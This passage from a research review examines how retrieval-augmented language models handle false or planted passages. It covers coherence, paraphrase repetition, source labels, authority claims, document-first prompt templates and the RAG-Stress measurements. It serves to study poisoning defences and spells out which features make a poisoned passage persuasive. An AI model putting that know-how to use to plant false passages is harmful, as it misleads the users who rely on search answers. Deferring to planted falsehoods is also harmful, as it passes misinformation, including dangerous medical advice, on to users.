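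The 96% figure is for ChatGPT when it saw two passages that both contradicted its answer. GPT-4 followed such passages 91% of the time. Both rates exclude replies of "uncertain" and include cases where the passages corrected a wrong answer. These corrections make up a large share of the 96%, because ChatGPT's closed-book answers to these questions were wrong about as often as they were right, and the researchers used the true answer for the opposing passage whenever ChatGPT was wrong.

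Some experimental evidence suggests that coherence matters. Xie and colleagues gave the same models both kinds of passage. The models kept their original answers when the passage had swapped names, but switched to the planted answer when the passage was newly written. Since the models and questions were the same, the passages must have caused the difference. But the new passages also contained more direct support for the planted answer, so coherence may not be the only cause.

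A larger study, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), also found that fuller false passages mislead models more often. It compared a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same falsehood, using 31 open models and six kinds of facts from the ParaConflict test set. Every model gave the planted answer more often with the passage than with the single sentence. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. For the 8-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3, the share of planted answers rose from 39% to 97%.

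This comparison doesn't test exactly what *Three Regimes* claims, because the single false sentence was short but coherent, with no leftover clues to the original answer. To check whether length alone was responsible, Fouilhé and colleagues added a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and a question about a capital city. This raised the share of planted answers from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model (an older open family), but lowered it by up to 39 points in several newer models. Only elaborating on the false claim raised the share in every model.

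Other evidence suggests that swapped names alone don't make a model resist a false passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) used the same kind of edit with models that read many passages at once. When the researchers changed the answer in every passage, the models gave the original answer only 2 to 15% of the time. The passages were as incoherent as before, but none still named the original answer.

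Longpre and colleagues' own results are the strongest evidence against coherence as the full explanation. They used a measure called the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{\text{original answers}}{\text{original answers} + \text{planted answers}}$$

The ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in the training data and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. The researchers edited both groups of passages in the same way, so the editing can't explain the difference. The models resisted the false passages mostly when training on questions and answers had taught them that particular answer.

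The two studies also tested different systems. Longpre and colleagues trained question-answering models on a particular dataset, let them write any answer, and kept only the questions that the models had answered correctly from the original passage. Xie and colleagues used general chat models and had them choose one of two answers or "uncertain". Any of these differences could contribute to the gap.

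*Three Regimes* therefore explains only part of the disagreement. Its distinction between a lone passage and one that competes with an answer already in the prompt is well supported. When Xie and colleagues replaced one of two passages contradicting GPT-4's own answer with one supporting it, the share of answers GPT-4 kept rose from 9% to 65%. But the paper classes both older studies as cases of lone passages, so this distinction can't explain why they disagree. That explanation depends entirely on the claim about coherence, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the new experiments did not vary coherence.

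### Size, familiarity and wording

Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models generally kept their stored answers more often, partly because small models store fewer facts. None of the GPT-2 models or the smaller Pythia models could answer the test's authorship questions without a passage, so they had no stored answer to keep. Most of the models had reliable stored answers for capitals and official languages, so false passages on those topics did contradict what the models had stored.

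Facts about frequently mentioned countries were more resistant to false passages in 17 of the 31 models. The largest Pythia model still gave the true capital 11% of the time for the least mentioned tenth of countries and 75% of the time for the most mentioned tenth. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, did so 11% and 9% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model trained on much more text may store even obscure facts firmly, but their measure of frequency may also be a poor match for Qwen's undisclosed training data.

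The wording of the question had a larger effect than any of these factors. After a false sentence about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B kept the true answer 0% of the time when the prompt continued "Q: What is the capital of [country]" and 95% of the time when it continued "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The wording doesn't change the model's stored knowledge or the reliability of the false sentence, so a model that relied on sources according to their reliability would behave about the same with both prompts.

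The study used raw text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so users of a chat system might not see such large swings. Still, a figure for how often a model follows false passages may apply only to the wording used in the test.

### Training that rewards faithfulness

Developers have deliberately trained some of this deference into models. Longpre and colleagues saw reliance on stored answers as a fault, because their models ignored correct and up-to-date passages. To fix this, they added training examples with names swapped in the passage and treated the swapped name as the correct answer. This taught the model to give whatever answer the passage supported. On questions from the training set, the memorization ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

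The extra training also made the models more accurate on unaltered passages about unfamiliar subjects. Accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on test questions whose answers were new to the model and from 21.4% to 25.8% on news questions, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions. Because the researchers changed the training themselves, the experiment is direct evidence that training can make a model defer to the passage.

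A related experiment varied the quality of the passages used in training. Models trained on passages that often lacked the answer later relied more on stored answers than models trained on passages that always contained it. This roughly matches the calculation at the start of this section, as if the models had learned a value of p from their training data. Training only on correct passages doesn't teach a model that passages can be wrong.

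Benchmarks can also reward a model for following a false passage. FaithEval, a 2024 test of whether models stay faithful to supplied text, includes passages that contradict common knowledge, and counts answers to those items as correct only if they follow the passage. A poisoning test would count the same answers as successes for the attacker. A developer who raises a model's score on these items therefore also raises the rate at which it adopts false answers.

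There is a good case for this kind of training. A model has no information about a company's current prices, the terms of a private contract or last week's news unless a document supplies it. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that still names Argentina as football's world champions after Spain won the 2026 final. For such questions m is close to zero, and the passage is the better source even in a fairly contaminated corpus. Users also often want to know what is in a document, whether or not it is true. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement, for example, does not want the model to correct it.

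A false passage does harm when the model could have answered the question correctly without it. Sun and colleagues describe a passage on home remedies for toothache that recommends polishing the tooth with sandpaper and applying motor oil. A model repeated this advice, and GPT-4o, the grader, marked the response wrong because it was dangerous. The researchers classed this as a grading error, since the task was to answer from the passage. That is fair as a measure of reading, but GPT-4o's judgement would better serve a patient who asked a search assistant the same question.

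It is unclear how much of the deference in current commercial models comes from such training. Their developers don't release matching versions with and without it, and evidence from open models is mixed. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training made Qwen3 models keep their stored answers less often, by an average of 13 points, but made the instruction-following versions of Ministral keep them more often, by 21 points. The change varied greatly with model size and the kind of fact. The effect on deference therefore seems to depend on the details of the training, and the same is probably true for search agents trained by reinforcement learning.

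Longpre and colleagues also suggested that reliance on memory might protect models against poisoned documents with obviously false answers. They replaced some answers with names of the wrong type, for example changing the guardian of the gates of heaven from Saint Peter to the United Nations. When they replaced a number or date with a name on questions similar to the training data, the models still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. They did not report whether their remedy removed that protection.

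## What makes a false passage convincing to a model

People reading conflicting sources often consider who wrote them, whether they cite evidence and whether they sound balanced. Researchers have varied such features in the passages given to a language model to see which ones change its answer.

### Relevance and credibility

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that argue for opposite answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph from each side, told it to use only this text, and recorded which paragraph its answer agreed with. They paired each paragraph with at least five from the other side and showed each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

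They then had a language model edit the paragraphs that supported "yes". As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or a more objective tone left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding a line at the top saying the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence for either answer. Adding keywords also raised it.

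For every model except GPT-4, the win rate of unedited paragraphs rose with the similarity between the paragraph's vector and the question's. Wording that gets a passage retrieved may therefore also make a model more likely to follow it.

The models in this test date from 2023. The questions were contested, so neither paragraph was necessarily false. The researchers also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could judge credibility only from the writing. The results show that a credible style had little effect, but not that models ignore information about the source. Later experiments that named a source found much larger effects.

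### Repetition, number and order

A search on a disputed question may return five documents supporting one answer and three supporting the other. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) studies such groups with GroupQA, a test set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question and split almost evenly between the two answers. Four models answered each question without documents and then with all of that question's documents, and they changed their answers on 10.4 to 21.5% of the questions.

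Naphade tested the effects of the number of documents and of repetition on 200 questions, giving the models only documents that opposed their original answers, up to ten at a time. The documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

Distinct documents should count for more if their authors reached their conclusions independently. If each of three independent documents triples the odds of an answer, together they multiply the odds by 27. Three paraphrases of one document contain no more evidence than the original, so together they should only triple the odds.

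| Model | Answers changed, distinct documents | Answers changed, paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

All four models changed their answers more often with paraphrases than with distinct documents. The last two columns give the average number of documents a model needed before it changed its answer, counting only the questions on which it did. By this measure, fewer distinct documents were needed than paraphrases. With Llama, distinct documents were more effective in groups of one or two, and paraphrases were more effective in larger groups.

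Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate repeated statements as more truthful. The average question has fewer than five documents on each side, so the models may often have been given more paraphrases than distinct documents, which could explain part of the paraphrases' lead. But the models changed their answers after about two paraphrases on average, so on many questions a reworded copy changed an answer that the first version had not. Repetition therefore seems to have an effect of its own, which would help attacks that plant several versions of the same false passage.

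The models changed their answers much less often as Naphade added more documents when they started with one document on each side. In that case, Llama responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases, although some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. Naphade suggests removing near-duplicates from the search results and deliberately retrieving documents that disagree.

Naphade tested the effect of document order using one document to support each answer. All the models kept their original answer more often when the document supporting it came first, though the effect appears small (only 3.5% for Llama). Naphade interprets this as anchoring, in which early evidence influences how the model weighs what follows. The experiment recorded the models' answers but not how they processed the second document, so anchoring is only one possible explanation.

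Models' own accounts are a poor guide to what influenced them. Naphade asked Llama which document would affect its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama was right on 26% of questions, compared with roughly 11% for a random choice among nine documents. Wan and colleagues found little relation between a paragraph's win rate and how convincing the model rated it.

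### A small share of bad text

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, investigated whether a little bad text does more than its share of damage. They borrowed the Rescorla–Wagner model, a formula from the 1970s that describes how animals learn to associate a signal, such as a bell, with an outcome, such as food:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \left( \lambda - V_i - \gamma \sum_{j \neq i} V_j \right)$$

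V_i is the current strength of the association with signal i, and ΔV_i is the change after one more exposure. The total strength cannot exceed λ. The constant α_i reflects how noticeable the signal is, β reflects how fast the animal learns, and γ reflects how strongly other signals compete. An animal learns quickly from a new signal and more slowly as the associations approach the limit.

For a language model, Wang and colleagues let V_i be the probability that the answer is based on text of type i, such as sound or unsound text. These probabilities add up to 1, and λ is also 1, so the formula simplifies to

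$$\Delta V_i = k\,(1 - V_i), \qquad k = \alpha_i \beta (1 - \gamma)$$

The paper divides by 1 − γ where the algebra gives a multiplication, but for any fixed k the curve has the same shape either way. Suppose k is 0.3 and the prompt contains no unsound text. Each unsound segment added then raises the probability of an unsound answer by less than the one before, from 0 to 0.30 with the first, to 0.51 with the second, and to 0.66 with the third.

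The comparison with learning is an analogy, since the model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is approximate. Other formulas with diminishing returns might fit the data equally well. The formula implies that a single sound segment should have an outsized effect in a mostly unsound prompt.

To test the prediction, researchers gave models 20 segments of text and replaced between 0 and 19 of them with inappropriate ones, rotating the positions. The table shows the quality of a small Qwen2 model's responses, scored from 0 to 100.

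| Inappropriate segments out of 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response quality | 74.1 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 47.8 |

One inappropriate segment lowered response quality by 12.2 points, almost half of the 26.3 points lost with 19 such segments. If every segment had done equal damage, each would have lowered quality by about 1.4 points. Adding one piece of fake news to twenty accurate segments reduced GPT-4o's response quality by 23%.

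Some of this first drop probably comes from how quality was measured. Quality is the average of two GPT-4o scores, one for similarity to a reference answer and one for the absence of inappropriate content. Adding inappropriate content to the prompt can lower the second score because the response can then repeat it. GPT-4o may also have been too strict, since it gave one model's responses 55.3 for the absence of such content, while human raters gave them 70.0. The inappropriate segments included hate speech and private data as well as falsehoods.

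The experiment supports an outsized effect on response quality, but it did not measure how often the models adopted a false answer. Choudhary and colleagues did measure this, and found that when one passage in ten was false, the models adopted its answer 17.6% of the time on average. The effect on answers may therefore be smaller.

### Labels that name the source

An operator can label each passage with information about its source. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, tested whether labelling a document as written by a human or by a language model changes how models treat it. For each question, GPT-4 and two smaller models answered from a set of retrieved documents, only one of which was relevant, and cited the documents they used. Abolghasemi ran each question twice, swapping the labels the second time.

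The models cited the relevant document 7 to 18 percentage points more often when it was labeled human-written and the others machine-written than when the labels were reversed. This happened even when a language model had written the relevant document. On Natural Questions, however, swapping the labels changed the share of correct answers by less than three points. The labels mainly affected which documents the models cited. Since only one document contained the answer, the test doesn't show which of two conflicting answers a model would choose.

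In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two versions of a passage with different answers, then presented one as a search result and included the other in the user's message. Six older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, gave the wrong answer more often when it came from the user than when it came from the search result, in extreme cases about three times as often. Changing the order of the passages made no significant difference.

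Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, found the opposite preference in most newer models. They tested 27 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with short statements attributed to a user, a document or both. They estimated how much a correct statement from each source raised the odds of a correct answer. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set.

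Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. Li, Chu and colleagues found that the training that turns a base model into an assistant shifted preferences towards documents. In the Llama family, the average ratio of user influence to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85. The older experiment's prompt may also have favoured the user's passage, because the user's message asked the model to read that passage before answering. When Li, Chu and colleagues replaced their simple statements with ones written for each question, users and documents had almost equal influence, so labelling text as coming from a user or a document seems to matter less when the text is more relevant.

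Most of the newer models accepted outside statements whether or not the statements were correct. On average, they accepted a correct statement from a document 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, but resisted a wrong one only 31% of the time when their own answer was right. For statements from users, the figures were 87% and 41%.

### Claims of expertise and verification

Two studies from September 2026 tested claims of authority without supporting evidence. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, without retrieved passages. They then repeated each question with an added sentence saying that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. They changed the source but kept the option the same, so the option's plausibility could not explain any difference in the sources' effects.

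The table shows how often the models switched to this option on questions they had answered correctly without the sentence. This is the misleading rate, measured with a bare claim instead of a passage. In the last three columns, the source is described only as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

| Model | Subject expert | Majority of people | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
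| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Across all four models, claims that an expert had chosen the wrong answer had a misleading rate of 41.1%, compared with 12.5% for claims that the majority had chosen it. The lowest rates in the table may partly reflect random switching, because the study didn't report how often models switched to the same wrong option after a neutral sentence. The models had little opportunity to question the claims, because they had to answer with a single letter and extended reasoning was turned off where possible.

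Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, let models write their own answers to trivia questions. A note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source overturned 45 to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not give more wrong answers. In all five open models, the same wrong answer had the least effect when the note suggested it tentatively and the most when the note claimed it was verified, so the wording mattered in addition to the mention of a wrong answer.

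They also investigated whether models respond to sources in the same way as to users who claim to be experts. For each kind of claim, they compared hidden states with and without it to obtain a direction v of length 1. They then removed the part of each hidden state h that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Removing the source direction lowered the rate at which three open models adopted the source's wrong answer by 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing the user direction lowered it by at most 11 points. The two directions' effects were less distinct when the wrong answer came from the user. In OLMo 3.1, removing either direction reduced adoption of the user's wrong answer by about the same amount. Still, the results suggest that training a model not to give in to its users may leave it vulnerable to false claims in documents.

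Most of these tests used a bare note, but Kumar and Chopra also placed the claim in a block presented as a retrieved document. Removing the source direction again reduced the adoption of wrong answers, by about 20 to 31 points. They didn't test a live search system, where the claim would compete with other passages.

A false passage can also present the true answer as outdated and its own as better supported, as CorruptRAG's passages do. They succeeded 63.4% of the time against Llama 2 on news questions, compared with 17.2% for Zou and colleagues' false passages. These claims may not account for the whole gap, because the passages differ in other ways too. News questions may also favour this approach, because their answers often do go out of date.

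### When following a cue is reasonable

A model may be right to give up its answer when an expert disagrees. Ravikiran and Vohra's models answered only 49.2% of the questions correctly without help, but 84.9% when the sentence attributed the correct option to an expert. As with retrieved passages, deferring is the better choice when the source is right more often than the model. The misleading rate counts only the questions on which deferring did harm, and the model cannot identify those in advance.

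This is a strong objection to treating every changed answer as a failure. If it is right, models should follow reliable sources more often than unreliable ones. Gemma switched its answer 1.3% of the time when told the source was right 20% of the time, and 58.6% of the time when told it was right 90% of the time. Claude showed a similar but weaker pattern. Qwen followed the least reliable source about as often as the most reliable one, so it apparently responded to the mention of a source but ignored its stated reliability. GPT-5.4 also responded little to stated reliability, though it rarely switched in any of these conditions.

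Models responded to other cues that did not indicate which answer was true. Wan and colleagues added a line about a paragraph's topic, which did not make its claims more likely to be true, and Naphade's paraphrases added no independent evidence.

How much a cue should count depends on how often it appears with true and false passages:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{false})}$$

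If 60% of the true passages on a subject cite an official source but only 20% of the false ones do, a citation triples the odds that a passage is true. If false passages cite official sources just as often, a citation should make no difference. Anyone who writes a poisoned document can easily add a claim that it has been verified, so such a claim is weak evidence in a corpus that attackers can edit. A label that the operator adds from its own records is better evidence, because the document's author can't change it.

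Making models less deferential can also make them reject correct information. Li, Chu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on examples with right, wrong and conflicting statements from users and documents. The trained model kept its correct answers 67% of the time when given wrong statements, up from 18% before training. But when its own answer was wrong, it accepted correct statements only 65% of the time, down from 92%. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether removing their directions also makes a model less likely to accept correct statements.

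## Instructions that put the documents first

Many operators of retrieval-augmented systems tell the model to answer from the retrieved documents and set its own knowledge aside. When a document is false, such an instruction can make the model more likely to repeat the false claim. Prompt reinforcement is the resulting increase in how often the model adopts false answers.

### Default prompts

Developers often build RAG systems with frameworks, software toolkits that include ready-made prompts. *Chat Prompts Customization*, a guide to the widely used framework LlamaIndex, shows a default prompt that tells the model to answer "Given the context information and not prior knowledge". *DEFAULT_TEXT_QA_PROMPT_TMPL*, a template in the LangChain framework, contains the same words. An older LangChain example begins "Answer the question based only on the following context". A prompt in *Authoritative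 Answers*, a lesson from the database company Neo4j, includes the line "Do not use your pre-trained knowledge."

Developers have good reasons to put the documents first. As Neo4j points out, a search can return documents that resemble the question but don't answer it, and the model might then make something up. The LlamaIndex guide shows how instructions change the response, using a system whose only document is an essay by the programmer Paul Graham. When asked who Joe Biden is, GPT-4o-mini replied that the provided information had no details about him. When the prompt told it to answer even if the context was unhelpful, it wrote a short biography from memory. The first kind of reply is usually better for a company's help desk, because a customer who asks about refunds needs that company's policy, not a typical one.

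LlamaIndex's default prompt for chat models also tells the model never to refer directly to the context in its answer. If the model complies and repeats a false passage, the user can't tell from the wording that the claim came from a document.

LangChain's current guide to retrieval describes an optional step in which a second model checks whether the retrieved material supports a draft answer. An answer taken from a planted false passage would probably pass, because the passage supports it.

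### Raising adherence on purpose

Early research on these instructions tried to make models follow passages more often. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) were concerned about models that ignored newer information. For example, GPT-3.5 named Jack Dorsey as the head of Twitter even when the passage named Elon Musk.

In one study, researchers took questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly without any documents and replaced the answer in each passage with a random name of the same type. Of the several prompts they compared, the most effective at getting the model to follow the passage presented it as a statement by someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion".

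| Prompt | Planted answer | Original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 59.0% | 32.1% |
| "based on the given text" added to the question | 71.9% | 14.4% |
| Bob's statement and opinion | 79.4% | 9.8% |
| Bob's opinion, an instruction to use the text, and worked examples with false passages | 90.9% | 2.8% |

The paper treats the planted answer as the right one, so it reports these changes as improvements. The memorization ratio fell from 35.2% to 3.0%. Because the model had answered all these questions correctly without documents, the middle column shows roughly how often the planted answer misled it, although the column also counts responses that mention both answers. Adding five words to the question raised that figure by 12.9 percentage points.

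The prompts also helped GPT-3.5 recognize when it could not answer. When the retrieved documents did not answer a news question, it correctly chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time with the basic prompt and 87.8% with the prompt that combined Bob's opinion with an instruction. With unaltered passages, the new prompts changed the share of correct answers by less than two percentage points. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the passages were reliable.

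*Intuitive or Dependent?* (Ying, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested two role instructions. The "dependent" role told the model to rely only on the prompt, and the "intuitive" role told it to rely mainly on memory. Without a role, GPT-4 kept a correct answer 50% of the time when given a false passage, and corrected a wrong answer 88% of the time when given a true one.

GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2 all resisted false passages best in the intuitive role and used true passages best in the dependent role. Always choosing the better role would raise the average of GPT-4's two scores from 69% to 80%, but the operator would need to know which passages were false. Ying and colleagues suggest choosing the role according to how reliable the retrieval seems.

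Other researchers have trained models to follow the passage. *Context-DPO* (2024) gives a model pairs of responses to passages with altered facts. It trains the model to prefer the response that follows the passage over the one based on the real facts, which the paper calls the "stubborn" response. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) also trains models on passages that contradict common knowledge, to discourage them from relying only on what they learned earlier.

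### One edited assertion, two instructions

*RAG-Stress* measures how often a document-first instruction makes a model replace a correct answer with a planted one. Zhou and colleagues compared the two instructions from the Tomb Raider case. The Strict instruction tells the model to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth" and to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The Soft instruction lets the model use the documents but tells it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts".

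Each question had a true passage and a copy with one assertion changed to support the planted answer. The researchers put the sentence with this assertion at the beginning, middle or end of the passage and kept the passages in the same order. Two versions of the passage, two instructions and three positions made twelve prompts per question.

They tested fifteen systems: seven models accessed through an API, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. The researchers turned off live search and supplied the passages themselves.

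The table gives the misleading rate for six of the systems on the TriviaQA dataset. The rate covers only the questions that each system answered correctly closed-book.

| System | Beginning, Strict | Beginning, Soft | Middle, Strict | Middle, Soft | End, Strict | End, Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.4% | 7.9% | 20.7% | 9.3% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1% | 6.6% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 19.1% | 8.4% |
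| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.9% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 7.7% | 28.2% | 16.3% |
| HY4-Preview | 30.1% | 14.1% | 26.8% | 10.3% | 32.5% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.0% | 23.2% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 44.5% | 30.6% |
| Search-R1 (search agent) | 51.5% | 40.0% | 45.7% | 40.0% | 51.6% | 44.0% |

The rate was higher under Strict for every system at every position. The average gap across systems and positions was 11.8 points on TriviaQA, 13.5 on HotpotQA and 10.9 on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions. Each comparison used the same question and passages, so the instruction must have caused the difference.

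Strict had little benefit when the passages were true. Averaged over the fifteen systems, clean accuracy under the two instructions differed by less than a point on each of the three datasets, though individual systems varied more.

The study did not include a neutral prompt, so the gap between the Strict and Soft prompts combines any increase from Strict with any reduction from Soft. The 12.9-point rise from adding "based on the given text" is a cleaner estimate of how much an instruction increases reliance on the documents, because the comparison prompt did not say which source to prioritize.

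*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in larger models. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had to choose between a correct answer they had given closed-book and a different one planted in a passage. A prompt designed to increase reliance on the passage raised the score for choosing the planted answer by 10 to 23 points. This score gives more weight to harder cases, such as implausible planted answers, so it isn't a simple percentage of questions.

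### Medical questions and other checks

Zhou and colleagues also used 1,000 medical exam questions in English and 1,000 in Chinese, with one of the exam's wrong options as the planted answer. Strict again raised the misleading rate for all fifteen systems in both languages. In English, GPT-5.6's rate was 21.4% under Strict and 9.8% under Soft. In Chinese, the rates were 23.1% and 10.6%.

| Group | English, Strict | English, Soft | Chinese, Strict | Chinese, Soft |
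|---|---|---|---|---|
| API models | 24.0% | 11.1% | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| Open models | 40.3% | 23.4% | 44.9% | 26.7% |
| Search agents | 49.9% | 40.1% | 51.1% | 41.8% |

Here Strict did have a small advantage with true passages. Its average clean accuracy was about one point higher in English and three points higher in Chinese. The comparison between languages is less informative because the two exams have different questions. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were misled more often in Chinese, but they could also answer fewer of the Chinese questions on their own.

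To check whether the results depended on the exact wording of the two instructions, the researchers wrote two more versions of each and tested them on two models, with 300 questions per model. The gap was 10.8 to 11.6 points for one model and 7.8 to 9.3 for the other. The effect isn't limited to one pair of sentences, although three pairs are a small sample.

Faulty edits to the passages did not create the effect. Six annotators examined 1,000 edited passages and judged that 88.1% supported the planted answer, kept the relation in question, read fluently and did not give away the correct answer. Counting only these passages raised the average gap from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

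The gap remained positive for all six systems in two further tests. One used random sampling to generate the answers, with five runs per system, and the other allowed longer answers.

### Search agents

The search agents often gave the planted answer even under Soft. Their average rate was 35 to 42%, depending on the dataset, compared with 23 to 27% for the open models and less than 13% for the API models. On TriviaQA, the agents gave the planted answer about as often under Soft as the open models did under Strict.

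Reinforcement learning could plausibly cause this. A search agent that earns most of its reward by extracting answers from search results may learn to trust them whatever the prompt says. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after this training, and the agents may differ from the other systems in other ways. Live search was also off, so the agents could not look for a second source.

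### Which position results hold up

Averaged over the fifteen systems, the misleading rate was highest when the planted answer was at the end of the passage, lower at the beginning and lowest in the middle. Under Strict, these rates were 37.0%, 31.4% and 30.3% on TriviaQA. The order was the same on the other two datasets and under Soft. This resembles the position bias between passages described earlier, but here the planted sentence moved within one passage.

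A paired test confirmed only part of this pattern. It compared positions on the same questions and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the questions. The two models each received 300 questions and had answered 220 and 198 of them correctly without documents. Under Strict, the rate at the end was 10.9 and 9.6 points higher than in the middle, and 6.8 and 7.1 points higher than at the beginning. All four 95% intervals excluded zero. The beginning and middle did not clearly differ, and no two positions clearly differed under Soft.

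The paired test supports a stronger effect at the end under Strict, but not the full ordering of positions. It also doesn't show that position matters more under Strict than under Soft, because the differences under Soft were in the same direction but too uncertain to confirm.

### What the stricter instruction gains

A document-first instruction could be worth using despite its drawbacks if it helped models correct their own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues examined this in a separate audit of 500 trivia questions, using compressed versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They measured harmful replacement (the misleading rate averaged over positions) and beneficial correction (how often a true passage led to the correct answer on questions the model had got wrong closed-book).

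| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replacement, Soft | 50.5% | 54.2% |
| Harmful replacement, Strict | 64.5% | 63.8% |
| Change in points (95% interval) | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Beneficial correction, Soft | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Beneficial correction, Strict | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| Change in points (95% interval) | −2.1 (−5.1 to 1.0) | +0.1 (−1.5 to 1.8) |

Strict clearly increased harmful replacement, with no established gain in beneficial correction. The intervals allow a gain of at most 1.0 point for Llama and 1.8 points for Qwen. A likely reason is that Soft already lets the model use a passage when it has no good answer of its own.

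This seems to conflict with Ying and colleagues' finding that the dependent role was best for using true passages. But their alternative, the intuitive role, told models to rely mainly on memory, which would discourage them from using any passage, while Soft tells models to override a passage only when it contradicts well-known facts. Telling a model to trust its memory in general can therefore remove much of the benefit of retrieval, but perhaps this narrower exception does not.

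Trivia answers rarely change, however. Strict might help more on questions about current office-holders or recent championships, where a model may mistake an outdated answer for a well-known fact. The audit did not test such questions separately.

Harmful replacement was much more common in the audit than in the main test, where Llama-3-8B's rates averaged 38% under Strict and 26% under Soft. The audit used different passages and moved the whole false passage between document positions, and nobody had checked its edits for meaning, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the main test's. With the true passages, the models gave the planted answers at most 0.3% of the time, so the edits caused those answers.

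### Whether the models are just following orders

One objection to these results is that a model that gives the planted answer under the Strict prompt has done what the operator asked, since that prompt is an instruction to follow the documents even if they appear mistaken. The gap between Strict and Soft would then measure obedience, which is usually good in a model.

Zhou and colleagues agree that the instructions make the direction of the effect predictable. They reply that their finding is the rate at which planted answers replace correct ones. They don't claim to have discovered that instructions affect knowledge conflicts.

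This is a fair reply, since an operator who copies a default prompt needs to know its drawbacks. An operator might reasonably expect a document-first instruction to prevent invented answers, but not to roughly double how often GPT-5.6 abandons a correct one. Models also often adopted the planted answer under Soft, which told them to prefer well-known facts, so the document-first instruction doesn't explain those cases.

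But the misleading rate doesn't distinguish following the instruction from making an error. Under Strict, a response with the planted answer follows the instruction but misinforms a user who wants the true answer. The same response would be correct for a user who wants to know what the document claims. For that user, GPT-5.6's rate of about 20% would be a poor result, because the model failed to report the claim about 80% of the time.

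That rate is also surprisingly low compared with Jeripity Venkata's test, in which five models gave the planted answer every time when told to use only the document. That test put a single false sentence directly before the question, whereas in *RAG-Stress* the rest of the edited passage and the other passages may have contained clues to the correct answer. The Strict instruction also makes the documents the "primary" source rather than the only one.

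### The same trade in arithmetic

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which increases a passage's influence without changing the prompt's wording. The system computes the probability of each possible next token y twice, once with the passage c and question x and once with the question alone. It then increases the probability of tokens that the passage made more likely:

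$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p(y \mid c, x) \left( \frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

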